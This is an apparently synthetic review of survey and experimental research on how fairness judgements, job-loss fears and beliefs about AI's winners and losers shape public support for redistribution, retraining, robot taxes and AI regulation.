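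The stories may have been too weak to produce a detectable change in policy views. They changed fairness judgements by almost half a point, so people evidently paid attention, but if perceived fairness has only a modest influence on policy views, the resulting change might be too small to detect. For the robot tax, the experiment rules out a strong link between perceived fairness and support, but not a weak one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the vague account runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.06. If every one-point increase in perceived fairness reduced support for the tax by half a point, the vague account should have reduced it by about 0.23 points, well outside that interval. If the reduction were only a fifth of a point, the expected fall would be 0.09 points, which the study could easily have missed.

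Seven of the eight policies were slightly less popular after the vague account than after the costs-only story, as would be expected for most of them if the link were weak. This is weak evidence, because the same people rated all eight policies, and those who rate one policy highly tend to rate the others highly too.

The stories also produced very little resentment. Even the harshest tables, with no price cut, no new skilled jobs and only 50 unskilled workers left, averaged 3.09 for fairness. The experiment therefore compared groups that mildly approved of the firm with groups that were almost neutral, and people who feel cheated might behave differently. The researchers similarly suggest that politicians who kept repeating a well-crafted message about fairness could have a larger effect than one short text.

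Another problem is that all three groups read about job losses. If reading about any job losses makes people want more help for workers, support would have risen in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the increase.

The policies may also have too little to do with the story. Retraining is a good idea whether or not a particular firm behaved well, and it's hard to see why one factory's conduct should change anyone's mind about skilled immigration. This seems the most natural explanation for most of the eight results, but it works less well for the robot tax, which targets exactly what the firm did.

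### Robots as a reason for layoffs

A similar experiment by Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, included policies aimed more directly at firms. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. For one group, the article gave no reason. For another, it said the company was automating part of its production. (A third group also learned beforehand that the World Bank had ranked the US government among the most effective in the world.)

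Mentioning the machines didn't change support for any type of policy. Ladreit combined support for higher taxes on firms and for tighter regulation of how they operate into a single measure of willingness to retaliate. The estimated effect on this measure was close to zero, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Support for helping workers didn't change significantly either, nor did support for tariffs and limits on immigration.

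After the policy questions, people answered two questions about fairness. They thought it was about equally unfair for the workers to lose their jobs whether or not they had read that machines were the reason. But when asked to choose between two statements, those who had read about the machines were somewhat more sympathetic to the firm. In the group that got no reason, 35.7% said firms are justified in replacing humans with robots that do better work at lower cost. Mentioning automation raised this by 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about 8 points.

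Ladreit overstates the case in concluding that people don't react against automation partly because they think firms are justified in automating. Most of these Americans chose the alternative statement, that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with robots, by roughly 64% to 36% in one group and 60% to 40% in the other. Reading about a case of automation didn't increase their support for limits.

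The comparison also depends on what people assumed when the article gave no reason for the layoffs. Some may have suspected greed or a move abroad, which could make automation seem more acceptable. This would fit Rodrik's view that people accept losing to better technology more readily than losing to someone who breaks the rules.

In the no-reason group, close to 75% already supported retraining and financial help, and 84% thought firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the workers they lay off. This left limited room for support to increase, although support for regulation and taxes on firms was lower and could have risen further.

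Ladreit also describes an experiment by Wu in which a story about automation at one company *did* increase demand for restrictions on companies' use of technology. This is evidence for the remoteness explanation, since a story about one firm apparently can change opinions on a policy that addresses what the firm did. But Wu's control group didn't read about any layoffs, so the job losses may have caused the increase rather than the automation. Ladreit's design removes the effect of the job losses, and the remaining effect is very small.

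### Rhetoric about the rich

In *Automation and the future of work*, Jeffrey (2021) reports an experiment with 2,500 UK residents in which one message about automation changed policy views.

Magistro and colleagues write in one passage that Jeffrey's message increased support for redistribution, and in another that there is no evidence of an increase. Jeffrey's own summary explains the discrepancy. Making people feel more vulnerable to automation left their support for redistribution unchanged or reduced it, but adding political rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair increased their support, especially among more educated people.

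According to *Automation and the future of work*, a short account by the Institute for the Future of Work, the rhetoric was that the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers. Many people have almost exactly this grievance about AI. It also differs from the unfairness that Magistro and colleagues measured. Their participants judged whether one company's decision was fair, while Jeffrey's judged whether automation distributes income unfairly across society. Someone can think a factory owner did nothing wrong by buying better machines and still object to factory owners ending up with too much of the country's income. The second opinion has much clearer implications for redistribution, which may be why it affected policy views and the first did not. Ladreit's results are consistent with this explanation, although they show only a correlation. People who thought the gap between rich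 and poor was unfair were more likely to support every policy except limits on immigration.

Jeffrey's experiment also makes it less likely that fear alone explains the effect of the rhetoric, since making people feel vulnerable didn't by itself increase support for redistribution. Fear might still matter in combination with unfairness. In *Automation anxiety, fairness perceptions, and redistribution*, Jeffrey and Matakos (2024) told people that automation could disrupt work in ways they might see as unfair. Among people hit by the job losses of the COVID-19 pandemic, beliefs about fairness increased both support for redistribution and willingness to commit part of a possible prize to charity. Jeffrey and Matakos suspect that these people were worried about being vulnerable to the next shock.

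However, a message that blames the rich both makes inequality seem unfair and suggests a remedy, since the people it blames have money to redistribute. Readers may have supported that remedy without much change in their underlying sense of justice. And because the experiment measured support for redistribution, it doesn't show that the same rhetoric would increase support for testing AI systems or banning them.

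### Paying to punish people who use AI

All these participants could call something unfair without giving anything up. Some newer experiments use real money, but they study workers who use AI rather than companies that profit from it.

*Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people accept pay differences that come from using AI. Workers in the United Kingdom either count zeros in a grid of numbers or write a very short children's story about an adventure in space, some of them with help from a chatbot. The better performer in each pair provisionally receives €6 and the other receives nothing. A spectator then learns who did better and, where a chatbot was available, who relied on it more, and can redistribute the money. The measure of inequality is the final gap in pay divided by €6, so a spectator who moves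 €2 to the loser leaves a gap of €2 and an inequality of one-third.

The team expects spectators to see AI as a useful tool in the counting task, and so to redistribute no more than when nobody has a chatbot. In the story-writing task, the team expects them to see AI as a form of cheating and to redistribute more. The team has presented the design and these predictions, but no results appear to be public yet.

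*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports the results of an experiment in which people could pay to destroy others' earnings. In the first phase, people earned up to £1 by counting emojis in pictures, and some of them could get the answer from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the second phase, 491 UK residents each received 40p and could spend some of it to destroy these earnings. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p, and they got nothing in return. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had used the model for every answer.

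The 36% isn't all a response to AI, because some people in experiments like this destroy others' money for no apparent reason. Better evidence that participants were punishing AI use is that the destruction increased steadily with the number of answers someone had taken from the model. All the targets had perfect scores, so participants weren't punishing bad work. They also destroyed more money belonging to people who said they hadn't used AI than to people whom the experimenters had observed not using it, presumably because they suspected some of the first group of lying.

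Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The AI Penalty*. Across 13 studies, 4,956 participants consistently chose lower pay for workers who used AI, including real gig workers. So people will act against gains from AI that they consider undeserved, at least when they can directly reduce an individual's gains. A voter who resents an AI company can't directly reduce its gains, and has to decide whether regulation, a tax or a ban would reduce them.

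## Warning workers that AI may take their jobs

In the factory experiment, changing perceived fairness did not change policy views. Other researchers have warned people that machines may take their jobs, without mentioning fairness. If such warnings create demand for taxes, benefits or AI rules, fear could explain much of what looks like grievance, but most of them changed policy views very little. The main exception is an experiment in which American workers learned how other people in their occupation rated the risk.

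### Warnings about automation in general

In Baobao Zhang's 2019 experiments, warning people about automation didn't increase their support for preparing workers. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the warnings also didn't change how much people opposed globalisation, so they didn't shift blame from trade to automation.

It now looks unlikely that the result on policy arose because people already knew about the threat. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that Zhang's information did change workers' beliefs about automation, though they call the results on policy inconclusive. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, similarly report that in a series of studies Zhang published in 2022, information changed beliefs about the risk but not policy views, whether it was general or about a specific job.

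But an average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found such reactions in a survey of 5,147 workers and job-seekers in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019. The survey's main message was a reassurance rather than a warning. It said that digital technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive, and cited a study of robots in 17 countries that found no fall in total hours worked.

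This made people less worried about rising unemployment, by about 0.15 standard deviations. People who started out optimistic about technology then wanted less government intervention, people with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists wanted the same amount as before. The interventions were redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment support and measures to get people into work.

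Worry about mass unemployment fell mainly among the pessimists, but they still wanted the same policies. Either this worry wasn't why they supported those policies, or it fell too little to change their support.

A separate group read that robots had shifted employment from less qualified to more qualified workers. This message had little effect, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected technology to affect workers unequally, with the low-skilled suffering most. The message described winners and losers, but nothing in it suggested that the winners, who were better-educated workers, had gained unfairly.

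The survey by Arntz and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence that fear for one's own job and concern about who gains are different attitudes. More than a quarter of respondents worried about becoming unemployed within five years, and more than half expected unemployment in general to rise. Respondents' answers about their own prospects, the labour market and inequality were only weakly correlated. People's jobs were strongly related to whether they feared unemployment themselves, but not to their views on the labour market or inequality. American left-wingers were about half a standard deviation more concerned about inequality than right-wingers with similar jobs and backgrounds, but politics mattered much less in Germany.

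The questions about inequality asked what technology would do to different groups, not whether that would be fair.

### Telling workers the risk in their own occupation

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers and job-seekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of "automation, robots and artificial intelligence" within ten years. The average answer was a 35% chance. Of the respondents, 18% saw no risk and 3% were certain it would happen.

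Half of the sample then saw a figure for their occupation next to their own estimate. If the figure was 45%, a worker who had estimated 10% would get 35 points of bad news, and one who had estimated 70% would get 25 points of good news. About 55% of those who saw a figure got bad news.

The numbers were averages of what other workers had guessed in a 2020 survey. Some participants read that they came from people in similar jobs, and others that they came from a study by expert economists at Oxford. The stated source made no significant difference to the results. Golin and Rauh only needed the numbers to change how threatened people felt, and they don't defend them as forecasts.

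Bad news made people want more redistribution, but good news did not clearly make them want less. In the table, "very bad" news means a figure at least 50 points above the worker's own estimate, and "bad" news means a figure less than 50 points above it.

| Outcome | Good news | Bad news | Very bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution | No clear effect | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.34 standard deviations |
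| Preferred level of basic income | No clear effect | About 27% higher | More than doubled |
| Stated chance of joining or staying in a union | No effect | +2.8 points | +9.3 points |

The redistribution measure combines preferred tax rates on income and on robots with views on unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income. An increase of 0.34 standard deviations would move an average worker past about 13 of every 100 others.

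The basic income result is probably less dramatic than it looks. Golin and Rauh measured basic income amounts on a logarithmic scale, where going from nothing to $1,000 a month counts for ten times as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. If one in nine of the workers who got very bad news switched from nothing to $1,000, that alone would produce the whole increase.

The evidence on a robot tax is weak too. The preferred rate rose by about 2 percentage points for every 100 points of bad news, but the pattern was inconclusive when Golin and Rauh separated good news from bad. Very bad news had a clearer effect on ordinary income tax, raising the preferred average rate by 4 percentage points. Workers looked to the state and to unions for protection, but very bad news didn't make them more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation.

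These effects are much smaller than an ordinary survey would suggest. Among workers who were shown no number, those who thought automation posed no risk to their jobs wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted a rate of about a third. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the groups. But even after Golin and Rauh controlled for occupation, earnings and several personality traits, workers certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on support for redistribution than workers who saw no risk. Receiving 100 points of bad news raised the score by only 0.22 standard deviations, about a quarter as much.

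Some workers may not have believed the "45%" they read, which would explain part of the shortfall. The rest suggests that much of the correlation has other causes. Golin and Rauh give the example of workers who find it hard to learn new skills and may therefore both fear automation and want a generous welfare state.

Although none of the numbers concerned fairness, very bad news also increased the share of workers who considered inequality a problem, by 10 percentage points. A threat to one's own job may therefore make the whole economy look worse, which could be one way grievances start. This reading is tentative because Golin and Rauh tested many outcomes, and their combined measure of populist attitudes, which includes distrust of politicians and hostility to elites, didn't change significantly.

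### Trying ChatGPT and hearing forecasts

Haslberger and colleagues took a more direct approach in July 2023 by having people use the technology. They recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts, although most rarely used it. Everyone had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

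They had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but it did neither. People who used it were no more likely to expect to lose their job to a machine, or to a person with better technical skills. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see benefits in AI, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of AI.

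They nevertheless became more supportive of government help with training. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose on average, but these effects were borderline. The journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), emphasises the result on training and similar "activating" policies, which help people find or keep work.

Haslberger and colleagues think people saw how capable ChatGPT was and worried about others who might lose out, even though they felt safe themselves. This sociotropic explanation may be right, but the researchers proposed it only after their original predictions failed, and their questions didn't measure worry about other people's jobs. Self-interest could also explain the result. The question was about training for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills, and someone who has just found a tool useful might want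 training in using it.

Men and women also responded differently, which the averages don't show. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and reduced women's by the same amount. The increase in support for training came entirely from men. Neither explanation predicts these differences, and the sample had too few women to study them well.

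In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings have more effect when the threat is nearer. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group was given no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies that included retraining, a basic income and limits on automation.

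Policy views hardly changed. The three forecasts together made people modestly more worried about losing work to technology, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable. That is plausible, but the 2060 result could also be chance, because people who read the 2026 forecast were not significantly more or less worried than people who read a later one. A forecast of mass replacement within two years might seem more believable to people who now use AI at work than it did to Americans in early 2024.

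Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, measured support for AI regulation as their main outcome. One group read about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, another read about how it would affect white-collar work that depends on thinking, and a comparison group read something unrelated. The researchers expected both messages to increase support for regulating AI, especially among people who did the kind of work described. The effects were modest on average, but strong and in the predicted direction among people who knew more about technology.

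People with more technical knowledge may find it easier to see how a story about AI applies to their own work. They may also have a clearer idea of what regulating AI would involve. Either way, the result doesn't show that they were worried about dangerous AI. Heinrich and Witko start by observing that workers have often sought regulation to protect themselves from labour market threats. A rule with that purpose might restrict layoffs without making AI safer.

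### Why some warnings worked and others didn't

A warning about jobs across the economy may not make workers feel that their own jobs are at risk. Ladreit's article about automated layoffs left readers' policy views unchanged. Golin and Rauh point out that it affected beliefs about automation in the economy as a whole but not in the reader's own occupation. People do seem to separate the two. In a poll reported in Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% saw AI as a threat to their own career, while 31% saw it as an opportunity and 38% expected it to make little difference.

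Personal relevance can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang's information about specific jobs didn't change policy views either. The size of the surprise also matters. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, good and bad news almost cancelled out, so the average figure was only about 2 points worse than people's own estimates. If they had compared everyone who saw a number with everyone who didn't, they would have found support for redistribution rising by about 0.06 standard deviations, too little to be significant at the 5% level. They found more because they knew each worker's earlier estimate and could separate those who got a shock from those who didn't.

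Other studies could easily miss effects of that size. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and comparing two groups would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.16 standard deviations or more. Their study is good evidence against a large effect of AI forecasts on policy views, but it can't rule out one as small as Golin and Rauh's average effect.

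The results also depend on which policies the researchers asked about. Most of these experiments asked about taxes, benefits or training, which help people after they lose a job. Someone who wants to keep their job may prefer to slow technological change. Haslberger and colleagues describe a 2022 Spanish experiment by Gallego and others in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Heinrich and Witko's results are consistent with this.

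Some evidence points the other way. Menon and Zhang asked about limits on automation and found almost no change, and the Britons who used ChatGPT became less favourable to limits on AI. But the forecasts barely increased worry, and using ChatGPT didn't make people think their jobs were at greater risk, so these experiments provide little evidence about what frightened workers want.

Golin and Rauh gave some workers a serious shock but didn't ask them about AI rules, so it's unclear whether they would have preferred restrictions to higher taxes. They may have wanted both. Joining a union can help workers get either, since a union can bargain for redundancy pay or try to stop a firm from automating.

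Haslberger has since presented a larger experiment, *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, with 3,000 participants each in the United States and Germany. Participants watch videos of either expert predictions about the economy or a personal encounter with AI as a "coworker" or "competitor". Each kind of video has a positive and a negative version. Participants answer separate questions about compensation, investment in skills, and "steering" the technology itself, so the experiment can test whether the videos' effects depend on how personal the message is and on the type of policy. Haslberger predicts that expert information will matter more for steering and personal experience more for compensation, but has not yet presented results.

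### Graduates who face worse prospects

A real threat to someone's career can last for years, much longer than the few minutes an experiment takes. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, looked for the effects of such a threat in the British Election Study, which has surveyed many of the same people repeatedly. Inglese's analysis covers students and graduates, not British workers in general. Inglese estimated how much AI threatened each field of study from the jobs its graduates tend to get, how exposed those jobs are to AI, and how the number of vacancies changed between 2017 and 2024.

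The survey measured something close to a grievance: whether respondents believed that ordinary people don't get their fair share of the nation's wealth. It also measured support for government redistribution of income. The answers could therefore show whether a threat to people's prospects changes their sense of fairness, their policy views or both.

Inglese first followed changes in the views of people who were students before ChatGPT came out, using three measures of exposure to AI. One measure was linked to a statistically significant increase in the belief that ordinary people lose out, and two were linked to a statistically significant increase in support for redistribution. The increases were tiny. For a fairly large difference in exposure (one standard deviation), even the larger increase in support for redistribution was equivalent to about 2 in every 100 people moving up one point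 on the five-point scale.

Inglese then compared how views changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed fields. This comparison better accounts for events that affected everybody at once, such as rising prices. The results for fairness were not significant with any of the three measures, and those for redistribution were significant with only one.

The estimates aren't precise enough to show that a threat from AI makes graduates want redistribution without making society seem less fair. In the comparison around ChatGPT's release, the margins of error for fairness are about 0.05 points either way, so an effect as large as the one on redistribution could easily have gone undetected. Inglese also calculated exposure from a person's field of study, not from what they said about their own prospects, so it isn't a measure of fear.

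*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that workers in Western Europe whose jobs are more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution. They are also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, so they have less reason to support redistribution.

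Income may account for some of this pattern. The most exposed jobs on Inglese's list include financial managers, lawyers and university teachers, while builders, gardeners and cleaners are near the bottom. Many people in the exposed jobs had reasons to oppose redistribution well before AI became a concern.

The two findings are opposite but compatible. Inglese's measure accounts for vacancies, so it comes closer to identifying people whose prospects are getting worse. The European measure includes everyone whose work AI could affect, even an accountant who expects it to do the tedious half of the job. Politicians who assume that everyone in an exposed occupation feels threatened will misjudge many voters.

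### Fear can also keep people out of politics

Fear may change what people want without leading them to demand it. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, 100 points of bad news made workers about 5 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't vote in the next presidential election, although the effect was not clearly significant for any single level of good or bad news. The increase in willingness to join a union suggests that some of those who had given up on elections were still open to collective action.

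Researchers at LMU Munich and the University of Vienna found a similar pattern for AI. People who believe more strongly that AI replaces human labour are less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debates about future technology, and the researchers report that the belief is the cause (AlphaGalileo, *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*). This withdrawal might help explain why AI has not yet become strongly polarising in advanced democracies, a question that Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigate in the United States, Germany and Italy.

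## Beliefs about winners and losers in the United States and Canada

How people expect AI to affect others may shape their politics as much as fear for their own jobs does. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, a team of political scientists surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov, asking whom AI would help and whom it would hurt. The team, which includes several researchers from the 2022 factory experiment, has used the survey for one paper on these beliefs and another comparing AI with offshoring (moving jobs to other countries).

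### Four sets of beliefs about AI

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,056 people's answers to questions about how AI would affect consumer prices, product quality, hiring and wages, and whether it would complement workers or replace them. For example, AI complements a lawyer if it drafts contracts for the lawyer to correct, and replaces the lawyer if it makes them unnecessary.

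The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into a few groups by the pattern of their answers. It assumes that the population is made up of these groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two equally large types of people. In the first, 80% expect AI to replace workers and 70% expect wages to fall. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. If the two answers are unrelated within each type, 56% of the first type and 2% of the second will give both. Somebody who gives both therefore has a 97% chance of belonging to the first type. Researchers have to decide how many types there are and what to call them, because the method doesn't determine either.

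Borwein and colleagues settled on four groups, which Magistro calls Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains in *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026). Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, create jobs, lower prices and raise wages. Substituters think it will replace workers and worsen economic conditions. Uncertains are undecided.

Magistro describes the Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, but Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarises a follow-up project, says they lack decisive views. Skeptics would have a reason to oppose new rules for AI if they think it is mostly hype, but not if they have no firm opinion.

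According to Borwein and colleagues, a "significant portion" of the public sees AI as a threat that will harm consumers and replace workers' skills. The mix of beliefs may have changed since 2023. In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten American adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase them, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Someone who expects fewer jobs isn't necessarily a Substituter, but that expectation doesn't fit well with being a Complementer.

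### Delaying job loss or adapting to it

Substituters are more likely to support robot taxes, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers prefer reskilling programmes and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Borwein and colleagues describe this as a choice between delaying job loss and helping workers adapt to it.

The Substituters' list doesn't include a ban. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) mentions outright bans on certain automated systems only as an example of what restrictive policies might include.

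It's also unclear what kind of regulation Substituters want. *Mapping the Mindsets* classes heavy AI regulation as a restrictive policy, along with immigration limits. But *The Coming AI Backlash*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), groups regulation with retraining and social spending as a sensible response to layoffs. Its examples are transparency in automated decisions, human oversight of high-stakes uses and liability for harm. These are mostly safety regulations, and they would save few jobs unless they also slowed companies down. A Substituter who supports "regulation" may be hoping for a limit on layoffs.

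We also don't know whether beliefs about AI cause the policy views. Limits on immigration do nothing to restrain AI, so it would be odd if people supported them only because they expected AI to replace workers. A general tendency to see one person's gain as another's loss could explain both. Chinoy and colleagues found that Americans with this outlook tend to want tighter limits on immigration, and they might also see AI as another competitor for a fixed number of jobs.

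Party politics is another possible common cause. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that Complementers tend to lean liberal and Substituters conservative. In the same article, Magistro says that attitudes to AI are "still very malleable". President Trump has embraced AI since the survey, so some conservatives may have changed their minds. The follow-up project will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, partly to find out whether support for restrictive policies changes as the groups grow or shrink. Repeated surveys would provide better evidence than a single one, although something else could still cause both changes.

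The survey by Borwein and colleagues also asked people what they expect AI to do, not whether they think the result would be just. People who expect both that workers will lose their jobs and that customers will be worse off can expect few others to gain besides the companies and their owners. This makes them the respondents most likely to have a grievance about AI's profits, though the survey did not measure that grievance directly.

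### People who expect to win or lose themselves

People who expect AI to be bad for workers in general may still expect to benefit from it themselves. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) uses a representative survey of Great Britain to study how the risks and opportunities people expect AI to create in their own work relate to their political preferences. It covers both risks and opportunities because they may affect someone's politics differently.

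Golin and Rauh's experiment supports that distinction, since only bad news clearly changed how much redistribution workers wanted. Self-interest is still hard to isolate in an ordinary survey, because people who expect to win may differ in age, education or politics from those who expect to lose.

In the United States, better-paid workers are more likely to expect to gain from AI. A poll for the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative found that four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*. A low-paid worker might resent this even if their job is safe. Comparing expected winners with expected losers would miss that resentment because such a worker is in neither group.

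### AI compared with offshoring

Borwein and colleagues' respondents also took part in an experiment in which each read four scenarios, either all about companies adopting AI or all about offshoring. In one AI scenario, smartphones became 50% cheaper, factory jobs fell by 25% and data science jobs rose by 25%. In another, prices and factory jobs stayed the same while customer service jobs fell by 25%. There were 81 scenarios, the number that four features with three possible values each would produce.

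*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in this conjoint experiment were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment, whether the cause was AI or offshoring. Prices also mattered a lot in the earlier factory experiment, and the new result makes it less likely that this finding was a quirk of how the researchers described the factory.

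It also suggests that AI companies could win a good deal of support by cutting prices, even if jobs disappeared. But in a scenario, the price cut is certain, and the reader learns about it along with the job losses. In real life, a person may hear about a layoff on the news and never connect it with a slightly cheaper phone.

People judged AI and offshoring by similar standards, but judged offshoring more harshly. The preference for AI was strongest among Democrats, and support varied more among Republicans and Canadians. The job loss is the same whether the work goes to a machine or a factory abroad, so the difference supports Rodrik's view that people care about how a loss comes about. It doesn't show that they find offshoring less fair, since they might just prefer the gains to stay in their own country.

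The same respondents rated five policies from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). Retraining had the most support, averaging about 4, whether respondents had read a scenario about AI or offshoring. Regulating whichever of the two they had read about came second, and more social spending came third. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2.

Retraining is popular with nearly everybody, but it isn't Republicans' first choice. The *Foreign Affairs* article claims that retraining was the favourite policy regardless of party, and Northeastern University repeats this. But the article later reports that Republicans gave immigration restrictions an average of 4.0, "even higher than retraining", which they rated at roughly 3.5.

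The article also says that almost nobody favours slowing AI down, but the five policies it lists don't include a slowdown, although some people may have had one in mind when they supported regulation. A person can also give all five policies a 5, so retraining's high score doesn't mean that people would accept it instead of limits on AI.

### How the cause of a layoff changes what people want

A forced choice reveals more about priorities, and Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) used one in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*. They recruited Americans in the summer of 2018 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read a made-up newspaper article about a garment plant. In six versions, the plant was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and only the reason differed. In a seventh, nobody lost a job.

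Participants then chose one of three responses for the federal government: do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. Among people who read about no job losses, about 70% chose assistance and 9% chose import restrictions. The table shows how many chose import restrictions after each version, adjusted for differences between the groups such as age and education. The last two columns cover people who supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016, excluding those who only leaned towards one of them.

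| Reason for the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| Bad management | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Production moves to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, where labour abuses can be common | 29% | 19% | 50% |

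Automation made people slightly more supportive of import restrictions, even though these wouldn't stop a plant from installing machines. Falling demand had almost the same effect, so people were probably reacting to the lost jobs rather than the machines. This fits Ladreit's later experiment, in which everyone read about layoffs and mentioning machines made no difference.

The answers about Cambodia fit poorly with the idea that unfairness drives the demand for protection. Di Tella and Rodrik had expected that mentioning child labour and unsafe conditions would make more people want tariffs, but overall it made no difference. Support for tariffs rose among Clinton supporters and fell among Trump supporters, though neither change was statistically significant. Perhaps people already assumed that Cambodian factories treat workers badly. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" added six points to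 support for tariffs, but prejudice or a fear of low wages could explain that just as well as a sense of injustice could.

The result for bad management is the best clue to how people respond when they blame a company. Bad management was the only cause that didn't significantly increase support for import restrictions, and the only one that significantly increased support for financial assistance. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward the managers with a tariff, which helps the employer as well as the workers. If people think about AI companies the same way, a grievance against those companies should make them prefer policies that help workers but not the companies.

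However, the study didn't let participants punish anyone or restrict technology, such as by fining the managers or forbidding the new machines. Even someone furious about automation could only choose a tariff, a payment or nothing, so the results can't show how many people would restrict technology if they could. The sample was also younger and better educated than the country as a whole, which Di Tella and Rodrik expected to make it somewhat less protectionist.

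### Blaming trade and immigration for automation

Some people may never connect their grievance with technology. Wu argues that American workers at risk of automation blame foreigners instead. In the 2016 election survey Wu analysed, people described their work in their own words. Wu matched these descriptions to standard occupations and gave each occupation a published estimate of how likely computers were to take it over, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain).

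This risk was still linked to opposition to trade and immigration after Wu controlled for education, party, nationalism and other influences. Compared with a worker at no risk, a worker whose job was certain to disappear had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration and about 1.4 times the odds on trade (converted from the published coefficients). Few workers are at either extreme, so typical differences are smaller.

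Workers whose jobs are threatened by machines may also face foreign competition, which would make their opposition to trade reasonable. To check this, Wu looked separately at people in jobs that imports hardly affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The link between the threat of automation and opposition to trade was about as strong among them, which is good evidence that import competition in workers' own occupations doesn't explain it. The check works less well for immigration, because a restaurant server can easily lose work to an immigrant living nearby.

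Wu didn't observe anybody misplacing blame. The survey questions covered trade and immigration, not who was responsible for people's problems. The risk estimates came from researchers, so many of these workers may not have known they were at risk. The survey does show that people rarely thought about automation in 2016. Only 3 of 3,650 responses to a question about the most important problem facing the country mentioned automation or technology.

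Experiments have had mixed results on whether warnings about automation increase hostility to immigration and trade. The *Foreign Affairs* article describes another study by Wu, in which telling Americans that robots threaten jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and Democrats more hostile to trade. But the factory experiment and Ladreit's found no overall change in support for restricting immigration or trade, and Zhang's warnings about automation didn't increase opposition to globalisation. Averaging over both parties could hide the pattern Wu found, since the other party's responses would dilute each party's reaction.

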